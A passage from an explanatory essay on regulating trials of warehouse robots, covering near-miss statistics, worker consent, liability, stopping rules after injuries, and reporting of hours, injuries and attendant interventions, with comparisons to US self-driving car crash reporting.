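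Near misses can reveal danger earlier than injuries can. Suppose the robots have 100 near misses for every serious injury. A fleet at the target rate would then have 100 near misses per million hours, and 30,000 hours without one would rule out a higher rate. This inference depends on the assumed ratio, which may not hold because a robot might avoid most near misses and still have a rare fault that injures someone without warning.

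Even with these precautions, an operator doesn't have the right to put workers at risk just because no laboratory test can replace the trial. Workers should be able to refuse the trial without losing pay, and someone other than the operator should have the power to stop it. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability. In a warehouse, sharing liability must not leave injured workers to pay for their own treatment. Visitors and passers-by can't give meaningful consent, so robots in shops and streets should need a stronger safety case before stage 1.

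Staging the release limits the harm. If each accident injures one person and the operator reports it at once, the trial ends after two serious injuries, however dangerous the robots are. A full release without a stopping rule would injure about five people a year if the fleet were ten times worse than the target. Waiting could also lead to deaths if the existing work is more dangerous than using the robots. This is a strong argument for self-driving cars, but it applies in the warehouse only if forklifts injure more people than the robots would.

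### What operators would have to report

A staged permit depends on accurate counts of injuries and hours, which the American reporting system for self-driving cars doesn't yet provide. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not how far their cars have driven. To compare Waymo with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues first had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 incidents, because companies often reported the same crash more than once. Companies had also completely redacted some of the crash accounts. The researchers conclude that reading the accounts one by one won't be feasible as the number of cars grows.

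Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, location and whether a person was supervising. They also want the regulator to mark one main record for each crash and to grade injuries on the scale that police databases use. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios. California's new rules already require companies to report mileage, hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars.

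For the warehouse robots, the equivalent would be a monthly report of operating hours for each site and software version, with every injury, unintended contact and protective stop. The operator should record hours near people separately, because if half of the 3.7 million hours took place in empty aisles at night, the trial would provide only half the intended evidence about working among people. The operator should also report each time an attendant stops a robot just before it hits somebody. Otherwise, close supervision would make the robots look safer than they are.

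Missing reports would weaken the result too. IIHS estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. If the same share of serious injuries in the warehouse went unreported, 3 million hours without a reported injury would rule out only rates above 1.5 per million hours, rather than rates above 1. An inspector could look for missing cases by comparing the operator's reports with the robots' logs, first-aid records and compensation claims.
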